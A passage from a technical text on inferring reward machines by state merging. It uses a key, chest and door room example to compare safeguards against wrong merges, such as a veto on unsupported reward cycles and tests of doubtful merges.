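On the third sample, this blocks the harmful merge of nodes k and kc, but it also blocks the only useful merge, which combined the node after a failed attempt on the chest with the starting state. No nodes merge, so the result is the prefix tree. The tree has no transitions after that failed attempt, which leaves c, k, c, d undefined.

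More data helps only partly. From the six traces that are enough for RPNI, the rule produces five states when three are enough. It never merges the node just after the chest opens with the nodes one event later, because the traces record no event that they share. The door is recorded only at the later nodes, so the machine has no reward for k, c, d, which is the best plan for this room. An agent that avoids undefined transitions has to take an extra step and earns 4.545 instead of 4.95.

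The rule can also fail to block a bad merge. Suppose the third sample gains two more traces: k, k with rewards 0, 0, and k, c, k with rewards 0, 1, 0. Taking the key again then gives a reward of 0 at both node k and node kc. These rewards match, so the two nodes merge and the false loop on c returns.

Such matches are common in tasks where most rewards are 0, and raising the minimum only requires more of them. A better remedy is to ignore events that always give the same reward, as DB-RPNI does with its inputs before merging. In the room, k would then no longer count as evidence.

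### Adding knowledge from outside the traces

People often know something about a task that isn't in the traces. Lambeau, Damas and Dupont (2008), in *State-merging DFA Induction Algorithms with Mandatory Merge Constraints*, note that this domain knowledge can provide additional pairs of states that must not be merged. Their mandatory merge constraints instead specify states that must be merged.

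In the room example, someone could mark each tree node as "chest open" or "chest shut" and forbid merges between the two groups. RPNI would then infer correct machines from both the third and fourth samples. It would still merge the root with node k if given only k, c, d, since the chest is shut at both. A second mark for the key would separate them, but the two marks together would identify every stage, leaving RPNI nothing to infer. Marks are therefore most useful when they cover only part of the task.

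Knowledge can also take the form of rules about whole sequences. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) builds safety specifications into state merging for probabilistic automata, which attach a probability to each transition. The merging algorithms it starts from learn from demonstrations alone, so they have no failed runs to block an unsafe merge. Watanabe and colleagues published a method for learning under safety constraints in 2021, but Baert and colleagues warn that the complexity of its merging may grow exponentially with the number of states.

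A rule for the room could be that leaving gives a reward only after the chest has given one. On the third sample, merging nodes k and kc would break this rule, because the sequence k, d would earn 5 without a reward from the chest. Blocking the merge prevents this and also removes the loop.

The same rule does not help with the fourth sample, where the false loop is k, c, c and every rewarded exit still comes after a rewarded opening. A second rule, that the chest gives a reward only once, blocks both wrong merges for the new leaf and still allows the correct one.

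A program can check such rules by running them alongside each candidate machine and searching for a reachable violation. Writing correct rules is harder. If the chest did refill itself, the second rule would exclude the true machine no matter how much data the agent collected.

### A veto on unsupported reward cycles

A more general rule needs no knowledge of keys or chests. After each merge and its folding, the learner checks the whole machine for reward cycles. It undoes the merge if any cycle is unsupported, meaning that no trace has gone round it twice and earned the reward both times.

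The third sample shows how this would work with RPNI. The run includes the nodes where the episode has ended, which the earlier runs left out.

1. Node k fails against the root, because c gives 1 at one and 0 at the other. It becomes red.
2. Nodes c and d are leaves and merge with the root. Both merges create self-loops, but with a reward of 0.
3. Node kc fails against the root because of d. Merging it with node k would create the loop on c, which the trace k, c, d goes round only once. The veto applies, and node kc becomes red.
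4. Node kcd, the end of the successful run, is a leaf. Merging it with any of the three red nodes would create a loop that includes the 5 for leaving, and no trace goes round such a loop twice. It becomes red too.

| State | Tree nodes | k | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | root, c, d | 0, to 2 | 0, stay in 1 | 0, stay in 1 |
| 2 | k | – | 1, to 3 | – |
| 3 | kc | – | – | 5, to 4 |
| 4 | kcd | – | – | – |

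This is the correct chain from the start to the key, the open chest and the end. The self-loop on d is harmless because the episode is already over. The veto also puts the extra leaf from the fourth sample in the right state.

The learner can always satisfy the veto, because it can reject every merge and keep the prefix tree, which has no cycles. Since no accepted merge leaves an unsupported reward cycle, the finished machine has none either, provided that any filler transitions have reward 0.

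Unlike a ban on cycles, the veto allows loops that the task rewards. If the chest refilled and a trace showed k, c, c, d with rewards 0, 1, 1, 5, the trace would support the loop on c, and the veto would allow the merge. As before, a chest with exactly two coins would also pass this test.

The veto does not address skipped prerequisites directly. From the trace k, c, d alone, it still allows node k to merge with the root, so c, d gives 6. An exact search must also choose among several machines for the third sample. The smallest machines without an unsupported reward cycle have three states besides the end state, and they differ in which of these three states a failed attempt on the chest leads to. Two of the three options let the agent get past the locked chest without a key.

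In small machines, the graph checks are fast enough to run after every merge. But once a machine contains supported loops, the learner may have to list every loop to find the unsupported ones.

A more serious problem arises when a real loop appears only once in the data. Suppose the chest refills but the agent has only seen k, c, d. The veto keeps the stages separate, and with filler rewards of 0, the machine gives no reward for a second opening. An agent with γ = 0.9 leaves after one opening and earns 4.95, although opening the chest forever would earn 9. It has no reason to try the chest again, so it may never learn that the chest refills.

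A false loop, by contrast, attracts the agent, whose experience can then reveal the error if the environment supplies the rewards. The veto is therefore most valuable when the machine supplies the reward and the environment cannot correct the error.

### Predicting what comes next

Toro Icarte and colleagues do not search for the smallest machine. They set a maximum number of states and look for the machine that best predicts the next label. Let N(u, ℓ) be the set of labels that the traces show next when the machine is in state u and the last label was ℓ. The search minimises the sum of

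log |N(u, ℓ)|

over every step of every trace. A machine scores well if knowing its state leaves few possibilities for the next label.

The main example has three rooms along a hallway. Pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear at random in one of the other two, and eating it gives a reward of 1. A one-state machine predicts every reward correctly, because the label for eating a cookie is enough to determine the reward, but with only one state it cannot serve as memory. The best predictor has four states: no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the green room and a cookie in the blue room. Once the agent has found the green room empty, this machine predicts a cookie in the blue room.

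Furelos-Blanco and colleagues say that this objective avoids the overgeneralisation that can affect ISA, because it does not minimise the automaton. Their claim holds for the cookie, where the hidden stage affects what the agent sees next, but not for the room with the chest, where all three events are possible at every stage until the agent leaves.

On the third sample, every machine scores 3 log 3, so a one-state machine scores as well as the true one. This is because each trace has three possible first labels, and the only later steps, which come after k and after the sequence k, c, each have one recorded continuation.

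The method adds rewards afterwards by averaging the recorded rewards for each label in each state. In the one-state machine, c gives 0.5, the average of 1 and 0, and d gives 2.5, the average of 5 and 0. Repeating c forever is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), which is more than leaving is worth whenever γ is above 0.8, so the objective has produced a new spurious reward cycle. The machine also gives the successful trace k, c, d a total reward of 3 instead of 6.

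More data would not break the tie between correct and incorrect machines. If the agent tried every event at every stage, each combination of state and last label would have three possible next labels in any machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues' guarantee for unlimited data still holds because it allows such ties.

They also note that the reward can always count as part of the observation, which suggests a remedy. Suppose the labels distinguish a c that earns 1 from a c that earns 0, and likewise for the door. With enough data, a one-state machine then has five possible next labels after k, because the chest may be shut or open. A machine that records whether the chest is open reduces this to three. Two states are enough for it to get the best possible score, because while the chest is shut, the last label shows whether the agent has the key.

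The machine then needs the environment's reward to identify the label, so it cannot serve as the only source of reward.

### Testing doubtful merges

All the rules so far use whatever traces the learner already has. Gaon and Brafman suggest connecting inference to exploration, so that the agent collects traces that help EDSM make better merge decisions, but they leave this for future work.

In the room, a merge is doubtful if the algorithm accepted it without comparing any rewards. The agent can test it by taking an event recorded at only one of the two nodes and trying it at the other. For nodes k and kc in the third sample, there are two such tests:

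- Leaving with only the key (k, d) gives 0, while leaving with the chest open gave 5.
- Trying the chest again (k, c, c) gives 0, while the first opening gave 1.

Either result rules out the merge, but k, d is the better test because it ends the episode and so adds no leaf that could merge with the wrong state. Ordinary RPNI gets every defined entry right when k, d is the only trace added. Adding k, c, c instead produces the fourth machine and a new false loop.

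Tests like these also catch errors that the veto misses. If an agent has only the successful run k, c, d, the veto keeps node kc separate, but merging node k with the root remains doubtful. To test this merge, the agent tries c at the start and earns 0 instead of 1. From these two traces, RPNI with the veto separates all three stages. The agent doesn't have to act on a faulty machine first, as it would if it waited for counterexamples.

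Testing has drawbacks. A learner that tests the trace k, d gives up the 4.95 it could have earned in that episode, and in a real environment a test may be dangerous or hard to carry out. Some stages differ only after several events, so a single extra event may not tell them apart. A learner with only a fixed set of recordings cannot run tests.

Gaon and Brafman's other, less targeted suggestion is that the agent would, with some small probability, perform several random trials instead of inserting single random actions into its usual policy. This makes long detours much more likely. In the earlier grid example, single random actions had about a one in 100 million chance of producing the five necessary moves. If the agent instead devotes one episode in ten to random moves, about one episode in 10,000 starts with those five moves.

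### Which errors each safeguard stops

The table covers the three kinds of error that wrong merges cause.

| Safeguard | Repeated reward | Re-entered stage | Skipped prerequisite |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISA's three acyclicity rules | No | Yes | No |
| Same rules, no rewarded self-loops | Yes | Yes | No |
| States as sets of sub-goals | Yes | Yes | Yes, if order does not matter |
| Absorbing end state | Only at the end | Only through the end | No |
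| At least one matching reward | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Rules from outside the data | If a rule covers it | If a rule covers it | If a rule covers it |
| Veto on unsupported reward cycles | Yes, until two laps support it | Yes, until two laps support it | Only as a side effect |
| Predicting the next label | Not in the room | Not in the room | Not in the room |
| Predicting labels that include rewards | With enough data | With enough data | With enough data |
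| Testing doubtful merges | If a test separates the stages | If a test separates the stages | If a test separates the stages |
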